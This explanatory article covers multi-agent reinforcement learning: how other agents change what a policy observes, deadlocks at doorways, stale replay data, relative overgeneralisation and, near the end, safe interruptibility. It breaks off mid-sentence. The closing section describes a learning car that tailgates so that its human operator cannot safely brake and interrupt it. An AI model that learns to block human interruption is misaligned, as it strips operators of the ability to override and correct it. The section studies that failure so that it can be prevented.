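# How other learning agents change what a policy observes and lead it into harmful actions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

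## What does it mean for one agent to change what another observes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated warehouse or a real road. In each round, the agent receives information about the current state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which measures how good the outcome was. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it takes actions with good outcomes more often.

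What the algorithm adjusts is the policy, the rule that maps the agent's input to its actions. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, write it as a function π(s, a), the probability of taking action a in state s. Usually a neural network computes it. The agent's objective is the return, meaning the sum of all rewards up to the end of the episode, with later rewards counted at a discount:

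$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two steps later counts as 8.1.

An agent rarely receives the whole state. A warehouse robot's camera, for example, shows the aisle ahead but nothing behind the shelves. The part the agent receives is its observation, and its policy can respond only to that. If two states produce the same observation, the agent behaves the same way in both, even when the best actions differ. This is a problem even for an agent on its own, and it gets worse when there are other agents, because they help determine which state produced the observation.

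### Several agents in one environment

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) credits to Shapley (1953) and Littman (1994). It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) and a reward function for each agent. The transition function gives the probability that state s′ follows state s when the N agents take actions a₁ to a_N. Each agent's reward also depends on all the agents' actions. In most versions the agents move simultaneously, so none sees the others' current actions before choosing its own. When agents see only part of the state, the model also needs an observation function, which gives the probability of each agent's observation.

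*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives an example in which two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Any move may fail and leave the robot where it was. The state consists of each robot's two coordinates, and each robot observes only its own. But if some squares can hold only one robot at a time, a robot on such a square can infer that the other is elsewhere, without seeing it or hearing from it.

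### The environment as one agent experiences it

Take one agent, i, and suppose for a moment that everyone sees the full state. Agent i chooses its own action and has no say over the rest. The transition it experiences is therefore the true transition averaged over what the others are likely to do:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[ \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s) \Big]\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

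Here a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all agents other than i, and the product is the probability that they pick those actions. The function T on the right describes the environment's dynamics and is fixed. If another agent's policy π_j changes, T_i changes too, even though the environment and agent i stay the same.

With local observations a second dependence appears. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive the version in which agent i goes from one observation o to the next, o′. In slightly condensed notation it is:

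$$T_i(o' \mid o, a_i) = \sum_{s,\,s'} p_i(s \mid o) \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[ \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s) \Big]\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\; p_i(o' \mid s')$$

In this version, π_j(a_j | s) is the probability that agent j picks a_j given whatever it observes in state s. The new term, p_i(s | o), is the probability that the true state is s when agent i observes o. By Bayes' rule, it depends on how often each state occurs, which depends on how all the agents behave. For example, when a robot's camera shows an empty junction, this nearly always means that no other robot is near if the others move slowly, but if they move fast, one is more often just out of frame.

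If the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) makes this precise by including the other agents, and everything they have done and observed so far, in the hidden state. The construction even covers agents that are still learning, since a learning algorithm is itself a fixed rule from past experience to action. But agent i would then have to reason about the entire history of every other agent, which the paper calls intractable. If agent i leaves those histories out, the rules of its world will appear to change whenever the other agents change their behavior.

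The drift matters most for a frozen policy, which stops learning once it is deployed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change because others update their policies, even while its own policy and the objective environment stay the same. Deployment can itself cause this change, because people, institutions and other programs watch a new policy and adapt to it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* calls this effect endogenous non-stationarity.

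In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) trained teams in SMAX, a benchmark of simulated battles against an opposing team. Two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, reached near-perfect win rates against the default opponent, but their performance collapsed when the opponent's strategy changed. Teams trained against several kinds of opponent won about 60% of battles under conditions they had trained on, but only about 20% under new ones. Adding a module that inferred the current conditions from recent history narrowed the gap only slightly. Win rates alone can't distinguish a team that chose badly from one that simply faced a harder fight.

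### Blocking, taking and misleading

Another agent can affect agent i physically, by moving it or blocking its way. Goldman and Zilberstein describe two rovers that push the same obstacle from opposite sides, so each rover's final position depends on whether the other is also pushing. If agent i is one of these rovers, it may fail to move even if its policy is faultless.

It can also take reward that agent i would have had. If a second robot collects the last parcel, the first gets nothing for an equally good trip to the shelf. With a shared reward the distortion can run the other way. Maisonhaute and her or his co-authors would be the wrong people to blame for optimism on this point:

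 in the example Maisonhaute and colleagues give, one agent walks away from a resource at the moment its teammate collects another, the team scores +1, and the first agent learns to walk away.

Or the other agent changes agent i's input, and through the input its choice. Goldman and Zilberstein's rovers can carry flashlights, and one rover's light alters what the other sees. The light pushes nothing and takes nothing. Harm follows only if the second rover's policy responds to lit ground with a bad action. This is interference: one agent's behaviour changes what another observes, or what that observation implies, so that the other's policy picks a harmful or wasteful action. (The word also names an unrelated problem, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, study: learning about one state damages what a network knows of another.)

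In some systems, agents cannot interfere with one another. Goldman and Zilberstein point out that a game separates into single-agent problems if no agent's movements or observations depend on the others, the agents' combined observations determine the full state, and the total reward is the sum of individual rewards. Robots in different buildings come close to meeting these conditions.

Most real cases mix blocking, taking and misleading. A forklift that stops in an aisle blocks the robot behind it and may make that robot miss a delivery. It also puts a large object in the robot's camera view, and the robot's policy may respond by turning into a dead end. The mathematics of Oliehoek and colleagues does not separate these cases sharply, because an outside influence can act on a state variable, an observation or a reward, and adding a dummy variable turns the last two into the first. The distinction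 is still useful because a better policy could prevent some of these harms but not others. It could have avoided the wrong turn, but no choice helps a robot in a blocked aisle with no way round. Experimenters can probe the difference by masking, which replaces the part of the observation that shows the other agent with a fixed value.

### Unfamiliar inputs and changed meanings

An unfamiliar input can mislead a policy. For example, a robot trained among moving robots might meet one lying on its side across the corridor. Its network still produces an action, but nothing has trained it to choose a sensible one in this situation.

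The best action for a given observation can also change when another agent changes its behavior. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock. When the opponent changes its habits, the best reply changes too, even though the observed state before each round stays the same.

Distribution shift usually means that a policy meets observations, or combinations of them, at different frequencies in use than in training. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly. It takes the joint distribution of everything in one step (state, observation, action, next state, reward) and requires a change in at least one of the five mechanisms that generate it: the starting state, how states produce observations,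 how the system executes the policy, the transitions and the rewards. Differences that arise only because the agent itself has learned do not count. The paper also separates changes between training and deployment from changes during ongoing interaction. A new partner on the first day of deployment would be the first kind, and a partner that keeps learning would be the second. Either one changes the transitions agent i faces, but the environment's own transitions, defined over all agents' actions, stay the same.

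One of their examples shows why a change is harder to detect when the inputs still look familiar. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the side correctly. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera is mirrored. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time, so monitoring the observations alone would reveal no change, even though the agent is now on the right whenever it observes "left". The error may become apparent only once the agent moves.

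### Two robots at a door

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Robots A and B share a doorway wide enough for one. A stands in front of it and sees the door, with B on the far side. If A goes and B stays put, A passes and gets +20. If both enter, they collide and A gets −10. If A waits, it gets 5 whatever B does. Let p be the probability that B enters. Going is then worth

$$20(1-p) - 10p = 20 - 30p$$

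If B enters with probability p, A's expected reward is 20 − 30p for going and 5 for waiting, so going is better only when p is below 0.5. During training, B enters with probability 0.1, so going is worth 17 and A learns to go. Then someone replaces B with a robot of the same model that enters with probability 0.8, which lowers the value of going to −4. A's input at the door is the same as before and its policy is frozen, so A still drives in and collides four times out of five.

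In the formula, the true transition did not change. If both robots enter, they still collide with probability 1. Only the transition that A experiences changed, because A's chance of a collision when it goes rose from 0.1 to 0.8.

In the example, A's expected reward falls by 21, from 17 to −4. An A that knew all about the new partner would still lose 12, because the best it could do is wait for 5. A loses the other 9 because it acts on an outdated meaning of its observation. If p had risen only to 0.3, going would be worth 11, and A would lose 6 without making a mistake, because going would still be better than waiting. So a fall in reward does not by itself show that another agent has misled a policy.

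A hazard is a state that causes damage or stops the task, such as a collision or a deadlock, in which both robots wait for each other indefinitely. The opposite error occurs when A trains with the pushy partner, learns to wait, and then meets the timid one. A keeps waiting and gets 5 when it could get 17. Waiting is now a wasteful action because it uses time and brings A no closer to its goal. People may not notice this error because nothing breaks.

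A cannot do well with both partners by going only some of the time. If it goes with probability q, it earns 5 + 12q with the timid partner and 5 − 9q with the pushy one, so raising q helps with the first and hurts with the second. *Global Coherence* (2026) treats the general problem, in which several possible worlds produce the same observation and no action is right in more than one of them. With k such worlds, the probabilities of choosing each world's right action add up to at most 1, so in at least one world the agent acts correctly with probability at most 1/k. A new observation would help. A could remember its last ten meetings with B, or edge forward and see whether B brakes. Either would give A's policy different inputs for the two partners, so it could treat them differently.

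### Where a policy's expectations come from

Training made A's behaviour at the door reflect a value of p that A never computed. If A trained alone, p was 0, and going was worth the full 20.

Even if B was present, A may still have been an independent learner, an agent that learns as if it were alone and treats the others as part of the environment. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines independent learners as agents whose value estimates depend on the state and their own action, but not on other agents' actions. When going through the door yields +20 in one trial and −10 in the next, an independent learner can only treat the difference as randomness. It learns an average, which works well as long as B's behavior stays the same. If B is also learning, p changes during training, a problem known as non-stationarity. *Reinforcement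 Learning* (2024) describes the alternative, which is to model the other agents' policies explicitly and reason about them.

Self-play trains an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that many authors use the term more loosely, for any training in which all agents run the same learning algorithm, whether or not they share a policy. In the narrow sense, p is whatever A itself would do on the other side of the door. Two copies might settle on a convention, such as letting the robot from the north go first, and never collide again, but a robot from another manufacturer would not necessarily follow it.

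Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, although those systems will soon interact with each other. Testing the robot at the door in isolation fixes p at 0, so a policy that always goes will pass every trial.

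## Why do agents trained alone block each other or waste effort when they meet?

*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) describes two small simulations in which separately trained agents meet. In both, each agent does well alone on the map. When two agents share the map, one trails behind the other and achieves nothing in the first simulation, and both get stuck in a doorway in the second.

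### An observation of four numbers

Both simulations run on a grid. At each step an agent moves one cell up, down, left or right. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target, so a lone agent scores highest by taking the shortest route to its targets.

The agent observes only its own two coordinates and those of the nearest target, with distance measured in horizontal plus vertical steps. It does not observe the other agent. Altmann and colleagues kept the input this small because earlier work had found that agents with a restricted view cope better when their surroundings change.

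Leaving out the other agent did no harm during training, because no other agent was present. The researchers trained each policy alone with advantage actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which a second network, the critic, estimates future reward to help improve the policy. They then put the trained policies together on one map, much as a factory might combine robots from different vendors.

### The chase

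In the first task, five coins lie along a quarter circle, and the two agents should collect them all in as few steps as possible. Agent 1 starts on the left, equally far from the top-left and bottom-right coins. Agent 2 starts four steps nearer to the bottom-right coin.

Because of the tie, Agent 1's first choice is arbitrary. Suppose it heads for the bottom-right coin. Agent 2 takes that coin while Agent 1 is still four steps away, and the last two numbers in Agent 1's observation switch to the nearest remaining coin. Agent 1 has been walking away from the top-left coin, so the nearest one is the next along the arc, and Agent 2 is already on its way there. Both agents move one cell per step, so Agent 1 never catches up, and it loses the second coin and then the third in the same way.

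Agent 2 collects all five coins in 20 steps, with Agent 1 behind it the whole time. Agent 1 loses 20 points for its steps and earns nothing, and the job takes longer than it would have if the agents had split up. Checking only whether the coins were gone would miss both problems.

When Agent 2 takes reward that Agent 1 could have had, it also changes what Agent 1 observes. Agent 1's policy then responds to each new target as it should if it were alone. A policy that turned back for the top-left coin after the first loss would have done better, so Agent 2 is interfering with Agent 1's decisions as well as competing for coins.

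### The blocked door

The second task has two rooms joined by a single opening. Each agent starts in one room and has a target in the other. Altmann and colleagues reused the coin agent's code and drew flags instead of coins, so for the learning algorithm this is the same kind of task on a different map.

The two agents start equally far from the opening. Both take the shortest path, so they arrive at the same moment and neither can pass. The program stops after 30 steps without either agent reaching a target, and each has lost 30 points. An agent that gets through in 13 steps ends with about 37 points, ignoring discounting.

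When a move fails, the agent's position and target stay the same, so the four numbers it observes do too. In the evaluation, the learned agents always took their most probable action, which doesn't change unless the observation does. Each agent therefore kept trying the same move and never stepped aside, and a higher step limit presumably wouldn't have changed that.

Altmann and colleagues suggest that anomaly detection, which looks for situations an agent never met in training, could reveal the presence of an unmodelled agent. A detector that examined one observation at a time would probably miss the other agent here, because a lone agent could have the same position and target. The evidence is in the sequence of observations, where a coin vanishes before the agent reaches it or a move towards an open door leaves the agent where it was.

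### Correct alone, wrong together

The paper's definition of emergence captures what the two failures have in common. Let 𝓕 be a specification, a yes-or-no test of whether behaviour is acceptable, and let π be the joint policy of agents with individual policies π₁ to π_N. The system has an emergent property if

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the right-hand side is true only if every agent passes the test alone. In the two-room task, suppose the test is "reaches its target within 30 steps". Each agent passes alone, but they fail together, so the right-hand side is true and the left-hand side is false.

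The inequality also holds when agents fail alone and succeed together, as when two robots carry a crate that neither can lift alone. Only the harmful case, where agents succeed alone and fail together, matters for safety.

Altmann and colleagues trace the mismatch to the way designers build such systems. A designer has a goal for the whole system, here "collect all coins in as few steps as possible". No one can train an individual agent on that directly, so the designer writes a local version for each agent, in the form of rewards and observations. Training then produces a policy that satisfies the local version most of the time. That makes two approximations, and the paper's argument is mainly about the one that splits the global goal into local ones. (The authors also translate the problem into the safety-engineering terms fault, error and failure.)

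The chase violates the global goal only because the goal mentions steps. The definition is also a yes-or-no test, so it can't distinguish a system that wastes one step from one that wastes fifty.

The word "emergence" also makes the examples sound more mysterious than they are. The paper sorts emergence into four types and places its own subject in the third, which it describes as unpredictable. Nobody can predict the two failures from tests of one agent at a time, but anyone with the map and the starting positions can predict both by counting cells, which is how the paper itself explains them.

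### Planning agents fail in the same way

Altmann and colleagues also ran both tasks with planning agents, which have no neural network and no training. Such agents should avoid these failures if learning causes them. Each agent receives the complete map, works out the cost of moving between cells and computes a short route through the targets, using a quick approximation to the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest route through a set of points). Like the learned policy, its plan doesn't account for the other agent.

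The planners chase and block just as the learned agents do, which rules out explanations such as too little training or a network that generalises badly to unfamiliar inputs. In the two-room task, competence is part of the problem, because two agents that each take the shortest path are certain to collide at the door, whereas two clumsy agents would probably reach it at different times and get through.

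In *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, Grover (2022) reached a similar result for robots with hand-designed controllers. Robots whose starting positions and goals are geometrically symmetric always deadlock, even if their controllers have different settings.

So learning is not necessary for either failure, but the fix depends on why the other agent was left out. A programmer omitted it from the planner's model, so someone has to rewrite the planner to include it. The learned policy doesn't account for it because the policy was trained alone, and that can be changed. A learner that meets other agents in training at least has a chance to learn how they affect its plans.

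### Four repairs

Altmann and colleagues devised a separate repair for each combination of task and agent type.

For planning agents in the coin task, the reward for a step depends on the row. It is −0.55 − 0.05y, where y is the row number, instead of −1 everywhere. The penalty therefore rises from 0.60 in row 1 to 1.00 in row 9, which breaks Agent 1's tie in favour of the top-left coin.

For learned agents in the coin task, they changed how the program picks the target that the agent observes. Let |P(t)| be the length of the agent's path to target t and |P(j)| the length of its path to another agent j. The new distance is

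$$\lVert t \rVert = \begin{cases} |P(t)| + |P(j)| & \text{if agent } j \text{ is on the path to } t \\ |P(t)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, Agent 2 stands on Agent 1's path to the bottom-right coin, four steps ahead. That coin therefore counts as four steps further away for Agent 1, which goes up instead and collects the two top coins while Agent 2 collects the other three. Making the penalty equal to the other agent's lead makes some sense, but an agent one step ahead adds a penalty of only 1, even though it will still get the coin first. The paper also mentions that the penalty comes too late to help if two agents' paths to a coin cross only just before the coin.

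To test the coin repairs more widely, the researchers generated 20 layouts with 2 to 12 coins at random places on the quarter circle. Both learned and planning agents showed the failure in 15 of them. The repairs saved both types of agent at least four steps on average. The learned policies came from ten training runs on the original five-coin layout, one of which the researchers discarded because it had not converged. All 20 layouts placed coins on the same arc, so the results don't establish how often independently trained agents fail in general.

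The doorway needed stronger measures. For the planning agents, the researchers replaced the step cost with a curved function of both coordinates:

$$\frac{5}{y}\sqrt[3]{\frac{x}{4}-1}\;-\;1$$

This sends the agents around the middle of the right-hand room, so they no longer reach the door together. They need 16.8 steps on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16.1 to 17.5. As printed, the formula would also give 4 points for a step in column 8 of row 1, if the map extends that far, instead of a penalty. The planner still reaches the target, but a learning agent trained on this reward might learn to walk back and forth for points instead.

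The learned agents instead got an extra target, a cell in the corner. When both agents are equally far from their goals, one of them must visit this cell before heading for the door. This adds two steps to its route, and the pair finishes in 13 steps. The agent has to learn to reach the cell during training, and only six of the ten training runs converged.

The difference between 13 and 16.8 steps is weak evidence about learning versus planning, because one repair sends a single agent on a short detour while the other changes the routes of both. Without a repair, no pair finishes, so the 30 steps in the blocked case are only where the program stopped the run.

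All four repairs require someone to have already observed and understood the failure. They cover two agents on two toy maps. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that the environments are simple and that designers in practice may not know the global goal as precisely as the paper assumes.

### A faulty specification or a missing observation?

Altmann and colleagues blame an insufficient specification. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of failures in systems built on language models, adopts this explanation. It lists chasing and blocking under "task specification anomalies", alongside unclear prompts and badly defined roles. The label suggests that describing the task more carefully would fix the problem.

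The alternative explanation is that the task description was good enough, but the agents couldn't observe what they needed. This disagreement is partly about terminology, because Altmann and colleagues count the observation as part of the specification. But it matters in practice because a designer has to decide whether to work on the reward or the input.

The evidence suggests that the wasted steps in the chase came from what the agents observed. The researchers ran the same trained networks on the 20 layouts with and without the new distance measure, which takes the other agent's position into account when choosing which coin appears in the observation. The agents wasted fewer steps with the new measure, even though it changed only the choice of coin and left the reward and policy the same.

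The planners' repair, a row-dependent cost, stops the chase even though the planner still knows nothing about Agent 2. It works because the designer saw where Agent 2 was and chose costs that lead Agent 1 to the free coin, which happens to be at the top of this map. If Agent 2 started near the top-left coin instead, the same cost would send Agent 1 straight toward that coin. The paper correctly argues that the gradient would also settle other ties between two coins, but it would do so by row, without taking account of where the competitor is.

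Modifying the reward can make a policy choose some cells over others, which may be enough when the partner is fixed and always starts in the same place. If the partner varies, the policy needs some information about it, such as whether robot A is at the door. CQ-learning, for example, automatically adds such information where it is missing.

The paper does not include the experiment that would separate the explanations. That experiment would train agents alone and together, with and without the other agent's position in the observation, and compare all four groups on the same maps. Adding the position to agents that train alone should achieve little, because there would be no other agent during training.

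### When the robots do observe each other

The blocked door is a harder case because agents can block each other even when they observe each other fully. Suppose two identical robots approach a doorway from opposite sides and can see each other perfectly. Their observations are mirror images. If they run the same deterministic policy and it treats both sides alike, their actions are mirror images too, so either both go or both wait. More generally, Hammond and colleagues note that agents that do well in isolation can still choose incompatible strategies, even when they share a goal.

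*Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of situation in simulation. The learned policy observes the distance and velocity of every nearby robot and an estimate of how soon a collision would occur. Groups of four, six or eight robots had to swap sides through a doorway 1.5 metres wide or a corridor 5 metres long. In a second version, a program detected robots that had stopped making progress and used a conventional planner to work out an order for them to pass. The table gives the share of runs in which every robot arrived in time without a collision.

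| Robots | Doorway, learned policy only | Doorway, with planner | Corridor, learned policy only | Corridor, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.63% | 100% | 8.82% | 100% |
| 6 | 47.95% | 98.44% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 39.34% | 95.45% | 0% | 100% |

The exact figures are uncertain because the paper reports 100 runs per setting, which can't produce a rate of 15.63%. The number of runs must have been different in at least some cases. Some failures may also have been collisions. Still, the gap is very large, and the researchers describe the robots without the planner as stalling in front of the doorway, each yielding to the others. These robots got stuck even though they had all the information about their neighbours' movements that the agents in the two-room task lacked.

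Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, attribute the difficulty to the choice of how to pass. Their agents know each other's positions, velocities and sizes but not goals or intentions, and symmetric encounters can still end in deadlock. Their method uses reinforcement learning to choose which side to pass on. It avoided deadlocks and collisions effectively in simulation and on real robots, and its advantage was clearest in dense and symmetric situations.

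Seen this way, the extra target in the two-room task breaks the symmetry by giving one agent a different job. A better view of the other agent would not do that by itself. Remembering that the last move failed might also help, but if both agents remember it and both back off, they will meet again at the door.

Agents trained together have a chance to learn such an arrangement. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) compared jointly trained policies with rule-based methods on simulated warehouse layouts. The learned policies did better in complex, congested layouts, especially when training used information about all the robots and each robot then acted on its own. In layouts with plenty of room, fixed rules remained competitive and needed less computation.

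Finding out whether agents block each other requires running them together, however they were trained. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, advises assembling all the agents in the configuration in which they will work and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. Researchers don't always test for blocking. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow formally specified tasks, places policies trained in single-agent settings directly in environments with several agents but ignores collisions between agents, so two robots that drove into the same doorway at the same moment would not be penalised.

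## What goes wrong while all the agents are still learning?

Agents that train together can learn how the others behave, but because the others are learning too, that knowledge may be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. This is non-stationarity, which Maisonhaute and colleagues also call the moving target problem.

### How a learned value goes stale

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The number estimates the return that follows from taking a in s. After each step, the agent updates it:

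$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

The bracketed term is the new evidence, made up of the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards it. An independent learner's update has no term for the other agents' actions.

In the earlier door example, robot A correctly learned that going is worth 17 and waiting is worth 5 while robot B entered with probability 0.1. But B is also learning, and because most of the robots it meets at this door wait, it learns to enter with probability 0.8. Going is now worth −4 to A. The table shows how A's estimate of the value of going changes with α = 0.1. For simplicity, each update uses the average reward of −4 instead of 20 for each pass and −10 for each collision. The γ term is zero because nothing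 follows the encounter.

| Attempts since B changed | A's estimate for going | Actual value | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 | −4 | go |
| 3 | 11.3 | −4 | go |
| 6 | 7.2 | −4 | go |
| 8 | 5.04 | −4 | go |
| 9 | 4.1 | −4 | wait |

A drives in nine times and collides about seven times before it starts to wait. Every update moved A's estimate in the right direction, but too slowly. A higher learning rate would help here, but it would also make A overreact to single outcomes. At α = 0.5, one unlucky collision with the old, timid B would have cut the estimate from 17 to 3.5.

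The opposite error can last longer. Suppose the collisions teach B to hold back again, so that going is once more worth 17. A is now waiting, and Q-learning updates only the value of the action taken, so A's estimate for going won't change until it goes. If A picks a random action in 10% of meetings, and half of those are "go", it will take about 20 meetings on average to try the door.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that Q-learning's convergence guarantee no longer holds when all the agents learn at once, because the values each agent is converging towards keep changing.

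Two agents that learn at the same time may never settle into stable behavior. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how random a Q-learning agent's choices are over windows of 200 rounds. When another agent is also learning, the randomness does not fall close to zero, as it would for a lone learner on a simple choice problem. The paper treats this as consistent with the agents continuing to adapt to each other, but not as proof that they do.

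### Old experience in the replay memory

Agents with neural networks often store their experience in a replay memory and train on random samples from it. This uses the data more efficiently and keeps the network from overfitting to recent events. When other agents are also learning, the memory includes experience of how they used to behave.

Suppose A stores its last 1,000 attempts to go through the door, and its network learns their average reward. After n attempts with the new B, that average is 17 − 21n/1000. It takes 572 attempts to fall below 5, and by then A has had about 460 collisions instead of seven.

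In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that independent Q-learning often works well in practice, as long as each agent can gradually track the others. A large replay memory prevents this tracking, so earlier researchers had kept the memory short or switched it off. Foerster and colleagues tested two ways to fix the problem while keeping a large memory.

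Importance sampling gives each stored step a weight that depends on how likely the other agents would be to act the same way today:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}$$

At the door, an old record gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, if B stayed put and 0.8/0.1, or 8, if B entered. The weighted average of the old records is then −4, so A could learn the new value from old data. But a tenth of the records carry 80% of the weight, which makes the estimate noisy. To limit this, Foerster and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.01 and 2. At the door, that clipping would shift the estimate from −4 to 5, the same as the value of waiting.

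The other method adds a "fingerprint" to each agent's observation. Ideally the agent would know the others' policies, but their networks have far too many parameters to use as an input. Foerster and colleagues pointed out that the agent only needs to tell apart the policies that occur in its memory, which form a single sequence as training proceeds. Their fingerprint is therefore two numbers, the training iteration and the current rate of random exploration.

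The tests of both methods used small battles in the video game StarCraft, with three marines against three and five against five. Each agent controlled one marine and observed only the area around it, while the game's built-in AI attacked constantly. The reward was the damage the team dealt plus its remaining health at the end. The exploration rate took 1,500 of the 2,500 training episodes to fall from 100% to 2%.

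Agents with an ordinary, uncorrected replay memory beat agents with no replay memory in every setting, so stale data was better than no stored data. Agents without a replay memory did poorly throughout. For networks without memory of earlier steps in the episode, the fingerprint improved performance greatly and importance sampling improved it slightly. Combining them brought no further improvement. As exploration fell, most importance weights became tiny, so only a few stored experiences contributed much to learning.

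Recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, benefited less from the two methods. Neither method improved them in the three-marine battles, though the fingerprint did with five marines. A recurrent agent can infer from its teammates' random moves that the experience comes from early in training. In a test of this explanation, a linear model predicted the exploration rate from the network's internal state reasonably well, even when the network had no fingerprint.

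### How exploring teammates make the best action look dangerous

Learning agents also choose random actions to find out what works. When an action pays off only if a teammate does its part, this exploration makes the action look bad. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents receive the same reward:

| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 0** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
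| **Agent plays 1** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent plays 2** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The reward is highest, at 10, when both agents play action 0. But if the partner is still choosing uniformly at random, action 0 averages (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or −3.33, while action 1 averages −4.67 and action 2 averages 1.33. Both agents therefore gradually settle on action 2 and get 4 instead of 10. This is called relative overgeneralisation.

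The agents are then stuck, because each would need the other to switch first. Exploring less from then on doesn't help, since switching to 0 against a partner that always plays 2 yields 0 instead of 4. If the partner splits its remaining choices evenly between the other two actions, action 0 is better only when the partner plays it more than 6/11 of the time. In a milder game, which pays 3 for coordinating and −6 for a mismatch, *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the threshold at 2/5, still above the 1/3 expected from a partner choosing at random among three actions.

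Agents sometimes improve without reaching the best pair of actions. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this in the climb game, a common test in which the best pair gives a reward of 11 and some mismatched pairs give −30. The agents first settle on the safest action, then move to a somewhat better one and stay there.

Whether there is a penalty seems to matter more than its size. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses a 25-round game in which good coordination gives a reward of 10 a round, a safe alternative gives 2 and a mismatch brings a set penalty. On the same game, *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that three baseline methods scored 250 without a penalty. With a penalty of 25 they scored 50, the same as always playing safe, and they did no worse with a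 penalty of 100. A method with an "optimistic" update, which gives more weight to an action's better outcomes instead of using its average, scored 250 in all these cases. Such optimism suits games where the bad outcomes come from a teammate's exploration, but in the door example an optimistic A would give more weight to the 20 and keep driving into B.

Letting the critic see everyone's actions does not solve the problem by itself, as *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows with the climb game. The centralised critic can learn that the best pair of actions gives a reward of 11, but each agent's policy update still averages over the other agent's current behaviour, so the update favours the same poorer action.

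### When a human interrupts one agent and another learns from it

A teammate's behaviour can also change because a person overrides it. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined safe interruptibility for a single agent, which requires that an operator can take control and that the agent still learns the policy that would be best if the interruptions stopped. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi and colleagues extended the idea to several learners.

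In one example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road, with Adam's in front and Bob's behind. The cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to tailgate despite the small penalty, because tailgating prevents these slowdowns. When snow falls and Adam needs to brake, he can't do so safely. Giving each car an algorithm that is safe for a single agent would not help, because Bob has never interrupted his own car.

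El Mhamdi and colleagues could not simply require each agent to learn the optimal policy, since what is optimal for one depends on the others and most algorithms have no guarantee of reaching it. They made two demands on the learning process instead. The agents must keep trying every joint action in every state, however often people interrupt them. And interruptions must not affect how an agent updates its values after a given state and action. If θ is the probability that an agent follows an interruption when one is called for, then:

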